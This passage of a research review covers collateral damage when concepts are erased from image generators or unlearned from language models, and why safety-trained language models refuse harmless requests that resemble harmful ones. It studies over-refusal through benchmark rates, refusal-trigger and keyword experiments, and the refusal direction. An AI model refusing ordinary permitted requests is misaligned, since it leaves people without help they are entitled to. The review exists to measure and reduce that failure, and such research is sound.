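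Wang and colleagues then added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, with κ from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Average preservation again fell at every step, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. The rank correlations for individual methods were −0.7 for ESD and STEREO, −0.4 for EDiff and −0.2 for SalUn. These figures are hard to compare because erasure also varied widely. EDiff, for example, erased 92% of fish but only 32% of trees.

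STEREO gives the fairest comparison because it erased at least 93% of every target. Its published results across all ten targets give a rank correlation of about −0.81 between κ and neighbor preservation, compared with about −0.15 for ESD. κ therefore seems to matter for aggressive erasure, but the ESD results show little sign of an effect.

On the larger image generator SDXL, ESD preserved 90.9% of the accuracy on neighbors when it erased cat (κ = 0.65), 85.0% when it erased castle (κ = 0.72) and 77.1% when it erased dog (κ = 0.92). This is another perfect rank correlation, but three targets would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Uneven erasure does not explain the order, because ESD erased dog least and still harmed its neighbors most.

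### Neighbors that are kinds of the target

All five of dog's neighbors are dogs: puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that cannot draw any dog cannot draw a beagle, so STEREO's score of 1.81 may reflect thorough erasure rather than collateral damage. Most of bear's neighbors are also bears, but most of cat's are other species, such as tiger and lynx, and castle's include palace and cathedral. STEREO preserved neighbors better for cat and castle than for dog and bear, as we would expect if it removed only the target.

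The theorem has the same difficulty. Its assumption about L implies that two prompts with identical activations are equally likely to produce the target. If a prompt for a mare has the same activation as a prompt for a horse, its image must also show a horse, and erasing horses has to change it. Widening the regions by ρ brings in prompts whose images might not show the target. The proof relies on continuity for these prompts, but continuity does not guarantee that they move as far as prompts for the target do.

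The added targets show that this is not the whole explanation. The neighbors of snake and fish are all kinds of snake and fish, and those of car are all kinds of car or van, yet STEREO preserved 25.1%, 23.2% and 16.0% respectively. These targets also make it less clear what counts as success. After ESD erased snake, the model still drew cobras and pythons, which developers who wanted no snakes would consider a failure. Saha and colleagues likewise treated it as incomplete erasure when a model without "vehicle" still drew cars.

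Neighbors such as donkey, zebra and lynx are better evidence of collateral damage because they are not kinds of the target. Wang and colleagues show that erasing horse with STEREO also degraded donkeys and zebras, so some of the damage is real. However, their averages do not separate these neighbors from neighbors that are kinds of the target.

### Distance moved and images lost

The theorem sets a minimum for how far activations move, but a model could satisfy that bound and still draw every neighbor correctly. ESD moved the activations for dog's neighbors almost as far as STEREO did, 235 units compared with 257, but preserved 94% of the accuracy on them while STEREO preserved 2%. For castle, ESD moved the neighbors' activations 1.7 times as far as STEREO and did much less harm. The direction of the movement must therefore matter as well as its length.

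Wang and colleagues also offer a more direct test. If a method did only the damage that the bound requires, solving the formula for L should give the same value for every target. For STEREO, the values range only from 0.0032 to 0.0035. This shows that distance is nearly proportional to κ, but it doesn't show that STEREO is close to the bound, because they calculate L from the same distances.

The result also depends on taking κ from one layer and the distances from a later one, although the theorem uses the same layer for both. At the later layer, κ is 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat, 0.61 for horse, 0.91 for bear and 0.76 for dog. With these values, L ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.0050, and the rank correlation between κ and distance falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

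### Changing the overlap in a language model

Dogs and castles differ in many ways besides κ, so comparing targets cannot show that overlap causes the damage. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that unlearning worked less well when the forget and retain sets were more entangled, but it compared different splits of the data, which could also differ in other ways.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia. For a share of the training that ranged from 0% to 100% across the models, they let biology articles update only a small set of weights and trained the model to handle some of the other articles without those weights. The larger this share was, the further apart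 the model's internal states for biology and other subjects were.

They then made each model unlearn biology and compared the harm to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting. Under two methods, RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one. Under the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the most entangled model lost about 1.3 times as much as the most separated ones, a difference within the margin of error.

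The unlearning data included no medicine, chemistry or earth science, so nothing protected these closely related subjects. With gradient ascent, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on them as the separated models did. With RMU, the models' losses followed no clear order.

This is the best evidence that overlap causes collateral damage, although Wybitul and colleagues point out that their training may have changed more than the overlap. For example, it also concentrated biology in a few weights, which could make biology easier to remove even if the overlap stayed the same. The experiment tested broad subjects in small language models, so it supports the general overlap explanation rather than κ or its bound.

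### Overlap in text encoders

Hubness and cosine similarity are easiest to measure in text embeddings, but concepts may overlap differently in the network that generates the image. Wang and colleagues compared SDXL's text embeddings with its image network, using ten concepts and looking for neighbors only among those ten. In the CLIP text embeddings, κ was 1 for nine concepts and 0 for castle. In the image network, κ was 0.72 for horse, 0.68 for car, 0.60 for dog and 0 for the other seven, including pony, cat and truck.

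These results also show that κ can be asymmetric. Each concept has its own radius ρ, so pony can cover much of horse's region while horse covers none of pony's. Such overlap might cause one-way damage without any hubs.

FLUX, a newer image generator, also uses a text encoder called T5. Wang and colleagues tested four points in T5 and found that κ was 0 at each one for all five original targets. They still found severe damage when they used ESD on FLUX.

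| Target | Erasure | Neighbors preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 78.0 | 35.6 | 96.9 |
| Cat | 83.0 | 37.8 | 95.3 |
| Castle | 85.0 | 40.5 | 98.9 |

ESD erased dog from a similar share of images in all three generators (75% to 78%). But it preserved 93.5% of the accuracy on neighboring concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4, 77.1% in SDXL and only 35.6% in FLUX. If overlap in the text embeddings were the main cause, FLUX should have had the least damage, judging by its T5 embeddings. This is a serious problem for any explanation based on text embeddings alone, whether through hub counts or cosine similarity.

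However, T5 can have a κ of 0 and still represent related concepts as related. Its closest matches were sensible, such as puppy for dog and palace for castle, but they were 1.6 to 3 times too far away to pass the cutoff for neighbors. With no neighbors, κ is 0 by definition. The cutoff also depends on the other distances in a concept's group. At least a quarter of the pairs in dog's group were closer together than dog and puppy, perhaps because the breeds were close to one another. Cosine similarity could still rank related concepts correctly, even though κ shows no overlap.

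FLUX also receives text information from a second encoder, CLIP. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) explains that T5 provides one embedding per token, while CLIP provides a single embedding of the whole prompt, which adjusts the calculations throughout the image network. According to *NanoFLUX* (2026), the version that Wang and colleagues tested has both encoders.

The CLIP embedding substantially affects what FLUX generates. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) took another version of FLUX and replaced only its CLIP encoder with one from which they had erased nudity. On three sets of prompts designed to produce nudity, the success rate fell from 87–88% to 38–44%. Overlap in CLIP could therefore contribute to the damage in FLUX, but Wang and colleagues did not measure κ for FLUX's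 CLIP embeddings.

The damage could also arise in the image network. In the part of FLUX that processes text and images separately, Wang and colleagues changed the weights for images but not those for text. Related concepts could share those image weights even if their text embeddings were far apart. We cannot use κ to confirm this, because Wang and colleagues' estimate of κ for FLUX's image network is close to 1 even for unrelated concepts such as airplane and teapot.

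Wang and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive and do not claim to have found where the overlap begins. They averaged text embeddings differently from image activations, and the models differ in much more than their text encoders. Their version of ESD for FLUX also changed different weights and trained for 500 steps instead of 200. A controlled test would change only the text encoder and then erase the same targets with the same method.

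## The explanation from cues in the training data

Refusal training may also affect harmless requests because it ties refusal to words and phrasings they share with harmful ones. Kim and Kim give the examples "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?". If "shoot" is common in the prompts a model learns to refuse and rare in those it learns to answer, the model can lower its training loss by refusing whenever the word appears, which would make it refuse the question about photos too.

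The strength of a cue depends on how much more often it appears in refused prompts than in answered ones. If "shoot" appears in 5% of the refused prompts and 0.1% of the answered ones, its presence multiplies the odds of a refusal by 50. "How do I" gives no information about the right response if it appears in 30% of both sets. Developers should therefore be able to weaken a cue by adding harmless training examples that contain it.

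### Over-refusal benchmarks and current models

XSTest and OR-Bench are common sources of harmless prompts that look harmful. Typical examples ask how to kill someone in a video game or contain a phrase such as "without getting caught". Researchers wrote XSTest's 250 harmless prompts by hand and added harmful ones for contrast. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts, generated automatically in ten categories of commonly refused requests. The studies below use OR-Bench Hard, a subset of 1,319 prompts that are difficult even for strong models.

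Refusal rates on these prompts vary widely between models. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found in *Which Words a Model Fears* that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, refused 89% of OR-Bench Hard. They also selected about 250 of these prompts that most of their eight models refused, and Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, refused only 13% of them.

Companies report far lower rates on their own test prompts. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* cites a refusal rate of 0.23% on harmless requests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (safety report), gives rates of 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.04% for Claude Mythos Preview on harmless prompts about child safety. Anthropic places the later Claude Opus 5 among the recent models that refuse the fewest harmless requests, and its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes over-refusal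 as very low. The trend is not uniform, since Anthropic found more over-refusal in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity-related coding tests.

On RefusalBench, an outside benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused 33% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20. The refusal rate for Opus 4.5 is thus either 0.23% or 33%, depending on which harmless prompts the testers choose.

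Some refusals also come from separate classifiers that screen requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier so that far fewer harmless biology requests trigger it. The classifiers for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, still block some harmless uses, though Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card also says that stricter cybersecurity safeguards can hinder harmless users. These blocks reveal little about what a model learned from refusal training, so the experiments below matter more for the cue explanation.

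### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the explicitly harmful wording is removed. One harmful prompt asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine users. Its harmless parts include "create a video" and "Can you help me", and training pairs both phrases with a refusal.

The researchers extracted triggers by having the language model GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt and rewrite the prompt around them. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". The triggers in these experiments are therefore whole harmless prompts rather than single words.

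The researchers then had GPT-4o reword each trigger at three levels. Level 1 keeps every object and event but can change the words, level 2 can drop one object or event, and level 3 can drop any number of them. They tested a version of Llama 3 with few built-in refusals and the chat version of Llama 2, before and after refusal training that also included harmless examples. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

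| Prompt | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Training made both models refuse most of the triggers. This is good evidence that refusal spreads to the harmless content of harmful prompts, but weaker evidence that particular words are responsible. Level 1 paraphrases change the wording but keep the meaning, and they reduced refusals by less than one point. Refusals fell substantially only at level 3, where much of the meaning is also lost. Similarity of meaning explains these results at least as well as shared words do, although level 1 paraphrases often keep distinctive nouns such as "filing cabinet".

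The study also compared Llama 2's internal states for different prompts after training the model only on refusals. Among requests from Koala, a collection of ordinary dialogue, those the model refused had a higher average cosine similarity to their nearest triggers than those it answered. This nearest-neighbor measurement also supports the similarity explanation, but it may be circular. The researchers took the internal states from the last token of the prompt in the later layers, where two prompts could be close because the model is about to refuse both.

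### Training on the triggers

The proposed remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use these pairs as the harmless half of the training data. The table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, for the same version of Llama 3. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
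| Math problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| OR-Bench Hard prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

A model that refuses 96% of grade-school math problems is refusing almost everything, so cues from harmful prompts cannot be the main reason for the refusals. The harmful prompts and Alpaca instructions may differ in so many ways that the model can tell them apart without learning what harm is. It might learn to answer only prompts that resemble Alpaca instructions. Triggers differ from the harmful prompts mainly in the harm itself, so the model has fewer shortcuts for telling those two apart.

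The same study's reinforcement learning experiment avoids this problem. In that experiment, the Alpaca-trained model refused none of the math problems but refused 98.5% of OR-Bench Hard. Training with triggers lowered that rate to 57.1%, but the model had refused only 16.8% before any refusal training, so about half of the increase remained.

The remedy worked only when the harmless examples stayed close to the harmful ones. Replacing the original triggers with level 2 rewordings raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to 54.6%, and level 3 rewordings raised them to 60.3%, slightly worse than with Alpaca. Similarly, Amara and colleagues found that adding tigers to the retain set protected other cats, while adding houses did not.

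### Refusals tied to a single keyword

Kim and Kim tested more directly whether words can act as cues. They split each refusal in the training data into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains the danger. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on both parts and with 71% after training on rationales alone. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

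They then trained five versions of the model on the same 256 harmful prompts. For each version, they chose a keyword and added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contained it. The other responses contained only rationales. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each version complied with, out of 50 per keyword.

| Statement added for | Drug prompts | Kill prompts | Money prompts | Steal prompts | Shoot prompts |
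|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No keyword | 80 | 82 | 60 | 64 | 88 |
| Drug | 70 | 86 | 42 | 70 | 88 |
| Kill | 80 | 76 | 42 | 64 | 88 |
| Money | 86 | 80 | 36 | 64 | 88 |
| Steal | 86 | 84 | 42 | 52 | 90 |
| Shoot | 80 | 80 | 42 | 64 | 72 |

For every keyword, compliance was lowest in the version that tied refusal statements to it. Compliance in that version was below the average of the other four by 6 percentage points for "money", 16.5 for "shoot", and between those values for the other keywords, with a mean gap of about 11. With 50 prompts, 6 percentage points is three prompts, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance, but all five are in the predicted direction.

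This is the strongest evidence for the cue explanation, because the prompts were identical across versions and only the responses differed. It does not fully separate the effect of words from the effect of topics, since harmful prompts that contain "drug" also tend to share a subject. "Shoot" separates the two best if its harmless prompts mostly use the word in other senses, as in Kim and Kim's example about photography.

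The cue in the responses seems to be the fixed opening, not its apologetic wording. When Kim and Kim began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, almost as low as with a refusal statement. When they used 15 different refusal statements instead of one, compliance was 55%. If the response to every harmful prompt opens the same way, the model can predict the first few tokens from a superficial feature of the prompt.

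Kim and Kim also examined which parts of 79 XSTest prompts most influenced how the response began. After training with refusal statements, the most influential part was a risky-sounding word in 61% of the prompts, a word with little meaning in 30%, and the actual request in only 9%. After training on rationales alone, it was the actual request in 99%.

### The refusal direction

Much of the cues' effect seems to pass through one direction in the model's activations, called the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed it by taking the model's average activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding this direction to the activations for a harmless prompt makes the model refuse.

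Zhang and colleagues cite later studies that found several refusal directions, or directions that matter only under certain conditions. According to Chua and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that the direction also depends on where in the prompt researchers measure it. At the last token of the user's request, the same subtraction gives a harmfulness direction, which reflects whether the model registers the content as harmful. The refusal direction comes from the tokens between the request and the response. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and differed most in layers 20 to 28.

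A model can therefore refuse a prompt without representing it as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a model refused 59% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 8% of ordinary instructions, even though its internal harm score for the XSTest prompts was low. This fits the cue explanation, since a superficial feature could activate refusal directly.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar direction from words. They added each of 24 harm-related words to the ends of 96 prompts and subtracted the internal state produced by a neutral word of the same length. For 21 of the 24 words, the average difference had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with the average over all the words. Adding half of this overall average to the states for 256 harmless prompts raised refusals by about 6 points, so the direction has a modest causal effect at that strength.

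### Overlap by layer

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked at how well models separate look-alikes from harmful prompts. They plotted the models' internal states for 300 prompts of each kind along the two directions in which the states varied most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the two kinds formed distinct groups at layer 13 and overlapped increasingly in later layers. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern after layer 14.

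The overlap may mean that the model loses the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts before it responds, but it may also result from over-refusal. Chen and colleagues found that, before any further training, this model refused 74% of OR-Bench Hard, one of the sources of their look-alikes. If late layers mostly reflect the coming response, prompts that the model refuses will overlap there whether or not they are harmful. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a separation in other directions.

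### How gradients carry refusal to look-alikes

Chen and colleagues also explain why over-refusal can persist when the training data include look-alikes with correct answers. For a harmless prompt, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A small training step of size η on harmful prompts, whose average gradient is ḡ, changes m by about

η(g_r − g_h)·ḡ

where g_r and g_h are the gradients that the harmless prompt would produce with a refusal and with a helpful answer as its target. If ḡ is more similar to g_r than to g_h, learning to refuse harmful prompts makes refusal more likely on the harmless one.

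A simple model shows why this is likely. Suppose a response starts with either "Sorry" or "Sure", each with a probability of 50%, and training changes only the last layer of weights. Suppose also that the final states of a harmful prompt and a look-alike each have length 1, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. One training step toward "Sorry" on the harmful prompt raises m for the look-alike by 0.8η, and one step toward "Sure" on the look-alike lowers it by η. Chen and colleagues' training set has two harmful examples for every look-alike, so early in training the net change in m per look-alike example is 2 × 0.8η − η = 0.6η, toward refusal. Ordinary examples would offset some of this.

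The gradient account is a form of the similarity explanation because the size of the push depends on the cosine. This matches the earlier formula, where damage is the product of how similar two concepts' inputs are and how similarly their losses respond to a change in the output. Repeated refusals make the second factor large.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the gradients from harmful prompts have in common by computing the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies in their ten main directions. The share was 78% for harmful prompts with refusals, 57% for harmless prompts with the same refusals, and 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers. The repeated refusal text therefore accounts for more than half of the difference between 29% and 78%. After they subtracted each group's average gradient, the shares were 59%, 32% and 24%, so most of the remaining difference came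 from the harmful prompts themselves. Those prompts may simply be more alike than the harmless ones.

The theory predicts individual cases less well. Chen and colleagues compared the predicted change in m with the actual change after a single step on harmful prompts, and the rank correlations were only 0.24 to 0.37 across three models. The correlations should be close to 1 for a small enough step, so either the steps were too large for the approximation or the measurements were noisy.

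### What GOAL changes

Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, makes two changes to ordinary fine-tuning. It removes the part of each look-alike's gradient that lies in the ten main directions of the harmful gradients, and leaves the harmful gradients unchanged. It also adds a loss that separates the final states of harmful prompts from those of look-alikes.

Discarding part of the signal that teaches a helpful answer can help. If that part points the same way as the harmful gradients, following it can raise the probability of a refusal more than that of the answer. Chen and colleagues derived a condition for this and found that it held for 70% to 76% of look-alikes. The condition fails in the two-word model above, where the gradients for "Sorry" and "Sure" point in opposite directions, so the benefit presumably comes from later parts of the responses.

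The training set had 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that look harmful. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent. The average covers five sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, including XSTest and OR-Bench Hard.

| Training | Average compliance | Compliance on OR-Bench Hard | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 26.5 | 96 |
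| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.5 | 66.0 | 96 |
| With gradient removal only | 87.4 | 72.0 | 95 |
| With separation loss only | 86.3 | 69.0 | 96 |
| GOAL (both) | 90.9 | 77.0 | 96 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on data that included 100 correctly answered look-alikes. GOAL added 5.4 points on average, and its advantage persisted across five training runs. On Gemma-7B-it, ordinary fine-tuning lowered compliance on OR-Bench Hard from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%, so the data alone are not always enough. Three human raters judged Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to 200 look-alikes and counted 21.5% as refusals after ordinary fine-tuning and 10% after GOAL.

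These rates are hard to compare with those in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. For the same Llama 2 model before further training, that paper lists a refusal rate of 5% on OR-Bench Hard, while Chen and colleagues found 74%. Chen and colleagues used another language model as a judge, while *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* searched responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". It is unclear whether this explains such a large gap.

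### Words and closeness of meaning

Two kinds of harmless prompts would test whether cues or embedding similarity causes refusal. If cues cause it, a model should refuse a prompt that contains a trigger word, even when the prompt's embedding is far from that of every harmful prompt. It should also answer a prompt whose embedding is close to that of a harmful prompt but which contains no trigger words. If similarity causes refusal, the model should do the opposite in both cases.

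Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing prompts that keep their meaning but lose a trigger word. They took OR-Bench Hard prompts that each model had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing a word with little influence changed refusals by at most 2 points, so rewording alone did not cause the drop. In another 57 prompts, the influential wording was a phrase such as "without getting caught", and removing it lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points. This is weaker evidence because removing the phrase also changes the request.

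So individual words matter, but often most of the refusals survived the change. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the level 1 rewordings, which had almost no effect. A paraphrase that keeps the influential word would leave the cue in place.

Zhang and colleagues tested trigger words in unrelated prompts by adding one of ten words to the end of each of 20 harmless prompts, which Qwen3.5-4B otherwise refused less than 1% of the time. The words came from a part of the vocabulary dominated by sexual terms, slurs and violent crimes. They raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. But in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been refusing what it interpreted as a different, more harmful request.

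Neither experiment measured how far the edits moved a prompt's embedding. The effects of words and embeddings are also hard to separate in principle. Zhang and colleagues used only the input embeddings of 71,583 words to predict how far each word pushed Qwen3.5-4B toward refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Words with similar embeddings therefore tend to be similarly strong cues, and a model that learns to refuse when it sees one word will probably also refuse when it sees that word's neighbors in embedding space.

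### Trigger words after unlearning

The same reasoning applies to unlearning, where a cue would be a word from the forget set that later makes the model fail on unrelated questions. Xu and colleagues found that unlearning also changes a model's predictions for ordinary tokens in the forget set, though less than for tokens carrying the forgotten fact. Words that are common in the forget set and rare in the retain set should be most likely to become cues, since little in the retain data would restore the model's predictions for them.

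Ling and colleagues found that scores on a general exam dropped when a hazardous question preceded each exam question, which fits this prediction. The drop could have come from particular words in the hazardous question or from its subject as a whole. To tell which, a fair test would use a harmless preface with the same technical words.

### Whether a trigger word is a kind of hub

A word that occurs in many harmful prompts can create a hub, but only if it is rare in harmless ones. Suppose each of 1,000 harmful prompts has a list of its ten nearest neighbors among 1,000 harmless prompts. A harmless prompt then appears in ten lists on average. Suppose also that 300 of the harmful prompts contain "steal", and that the harmless prompts containing the word are always nearest to them. If only one harmless prompt contains it, that prompt appears in all 300 lists and is a large hub. If 100 do, they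 fill the 3,000 places in those lists and appear in 30 lists each, on average. If 300 do, they appear in ten each, the same as the average for all harmless prompts.

A strong cue has the same profile, because it too must be common in refused prompts and rare in answered ones. Changing the responses while keeping the prompts the same can separate the two explanations. In Kim and Kim's five versions, the prompts had the same embeddings in the original model, so any count of hubs there would also be the same, yet the versions refused different prompts. The training responses can explain this difference, which the prompts' positions in the original embedding space cannot.

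One column of their results does look like hubness. Compliance with harmless "money" prompts fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other four keywords they used, as the hubness explanation predicts for a request close to many kinds of harm. But these prompts also started with the lowest compliance, so they may just be fragile, like the concepts that Stable Diffusion drew poorly before any erasure.

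Zhang and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by trigger strength separately for each of their eight models, and 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. But a word's strength also depends on the prompt around it. For Qwen3.5-4B, "bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile when they added it to prompts that the model already tended to refuse, and at the 70th when they added it to prompts that the model almost always answered. Across the whole vocabulary, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32.

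Trigger words may also create hubs inside the network. At the position of the harm-related word, 70% to 88% of the change in Qwen3.5-4B's internal state was specific to that word. By the end of the prompt, the part common to all the words was twice as large as the part specific to each. A trigger word thus moves a prompt along a shared direction, and a stronger component along a shared direction makes a point a hub under cosine similarity. If trigger words cause hubs in this way, a hub count from the late layers would partly measure refusal itself.

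## Whether the same concepts suffer whatever is removed

The explanations differ most clearly on whether the same concepts should suffer each time. If hubness is the cause, a few concepts should suffer under almost every removal, whereas if similarity is the cause, different removals should mostly harm different concepts. Testing this requires removing many concepts one at a time and measuring all the others after each removal, as Bui, Vu and colleagues did in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*.

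### Erasing 25 concepts one at a time

Bui and colleagues' test set, NetFive, has five groups of five ImageNet concepts: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and devices. Each group has a main concept, such as "English springer", and four related ones. To choose the related concepts, they generated 500 images of the main concept and recorded the ten labels a classifier rated most likely for each image. "Clumber spaniel" was among the ten for 315 of the English springer images, and "border collie" for 39. Two concepts therefore count as related if the classifier tends to confuse them, whether or not their text embeddings are close.

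The researchers trained Stable Diffusion to treat the erased concept as an empty prompt, then generated 500 images of each of the 25 concepts. A concept's score G is the share of its images for which the correct label is among the classifier's top five. The damage to concept j from erasing concept i is

D(i, j) = G₀(j) − Gᵢ(j)

where G₀ is the original model's score and Gᵢ the score after the erasure. These values form a damage matrix, with a row for each erased concept and a column for each measured one. Four extra rows show the effects of erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" and "nudity".

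Erasing a concept mostly damaged related concepts. Erasing "English springer" cut its own score to zero and greatly reduced the scores of the other dogs, while most other concepts hardly changed. Erasing A could also damage B more than erasing B damaged A. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", whose scores fell even when "Taylor Swift" or "Van Gogh" was erased. When Bui and colleagues counted only the classifier's first choice, "oboe" lost more than 30 percentage points every time.

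Locality may hold only when developers erase one concept at a time. In another experiment, Bui and colleagues used ESD to simultaneously erase five of ten easily recognized and mostly unrelated classes, such as golf balls and churches. The average score of the other five fell from 98% to 56%. This fits the earlier worked example, in which removing ten concepts together damaged the shared direction far more than removing one did.

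### Splitting the damage into three parts

A damage matrix can show how much of the harm comes from repeated victims. The usual way to split it is

D(i, j) = m + r(i) + v(j) + p(i, j)

Here m is the average damage, r(i) is how far the damage from removing concept i exceeds that average, and v(j) is how far the damage to concept j exceeds it. The pair effect p(i, j) is the remainder. The table gives an invented example, with damage in percentage points and the pair effect in parentheses.

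| Removed concept | Border collie | Ambulance | Oboe | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 40 (+17) | 5 (−15) | 45 (−2) | 30 |
| Garbage truck | 5 (−13) | 30 (+15) | 40 (−2) | 25 |
| Van Gogh | 0 (−4) | 1 (0) | 32 (+4) | 11 |
| Column average | 15 | 12 | 39 | 22 |

The average damage is 22 points. Oboe's column averages 39, so its vulnerability is +17. The border collie's vulnerability is −7. Removing "English springer" does 8 points more damage than average, so without a pair effect it would do 22 + 8 − 7 = 23 points of damage to the border collie. The actual damage is 40, so the pair effect is +17. For the oboe, the same calculation gives 22 + 8 + 17 = 47 points. The actual damage is 45, so the pair effect is only −2. In this example, vulnerability accounts for 46% of the variation in damage, the removed concept for 20% and the pair for 33%.

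Hubness mainly predicts that concepts differ in vulnerability, with a few far more vulnerable than the rest. With a fixed cutoff, it also predicts that removing these concepts does the most harm. Similarity mainly predicts the pair effect, as in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, where damage is greatest for examples aligned with the deleted one. Similarity can also produce some differences in vulnerability, because some concepts have a higher average similarity to the others.

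The overlap coefficient κ from *You Can't Have It Both Ways* is a property of the removed concept, so it predicts that concept's effect. Overlap between two particular concepts is a pair effect. The split cannot isolate cues, because they depend on the wording of the training examples. To isolate them, researchers would need to remove the same concept with differently worded examples and check whether different concepts suffer.

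The split also helps explain why damage can be greater in one direction than the other, even though cosine similarity is symmetric and so predicts the same pair effect in both. Suppose erasing "church" lowers the score for "bell cote" by 40 points, while erasing "bell cote" lowers the score for "church" by only 10. If "bell cote" generally loses 20 points more than "church" whatever is removed, and removing "church" generally does 10 points more harm than removing "bell cote", these two differences explain the whole 30-point gap. The asymmetry that Bui and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that neighbor ranks explain the damage, unless it remains after subtracting both effects.

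In a real matrix, researchers would have to leave out the effect of erasing each concept on itself, because that effect is intended. They would also need repeated runs, because the split includes random variation in the pair effects. Bui and colleagues did not split their matrix, but their description suggests large pair effects within groups and high vulnerability in two concepts.

### Hubs or fragile concepts

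High vulnerability does not show that a concept is a hub. The original model already drew "bell cote" and "oboe" poorly, with scores of about 60%, though an appendix gives 60–80%. One failed "oboe" image shows a man but no oboe.

A small, uniform loss of quality can look like a large loss on one concept if that concept's score was low before the erasure. Suppose image quality follows a normal distribution and the classifier recognizes a concept whenever the quality exceeds a threshold. If an erasure lowers the quality of every image by half a standard deviation, a concept with a score of 99% falls to 97%, while one at 60% falls to 40%. The second concept would lose about 20 points under every such erasure, even if it were no closer to the targets than any other concept.

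The two repeatedly damaged concepts were the two that the model drew worst out of 25, which supports this reading. If repeated damage were unrelated to how well the model drew a concept, this would happen only one time in 300. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the repeatedly damaged concepts ("bell cote" and "projector") were also ones that the model had drawn poorly.

The affected concepts differ between the two models, but this does not rule out hubness. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different text encoder, and hubs vary between embedding spaces, so "projector" might be a hub in one space and "oboe" in the other. Bui and colleagues did not report the k-occurrence of any concept in either model.

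The two readings could both be true. In the earlier worked example, the hub consists only of what all concepts share. An image generator given such an embedding would have little information about what to draw, so being a hub could itself make a concept fragile. If so, comparing only concepts that the original model draws equally well might hide part of the effect of hubness.

Some evidence suggests that a low starting score is not enough to cause severe damage. When Bui and colleagues used ESD to erase all 25 NetFive concepts at once, scores fell from 79% to 66% for a group of insects and from 97% to 65% for furniture. Under the threshold model, image quality fell by about 0.4 standard deviations for insects and 1.5 for furniture, so furniture was damaged much more despite its high starting score. Furniture may be closer to the buildings and devices among the erased concepts.

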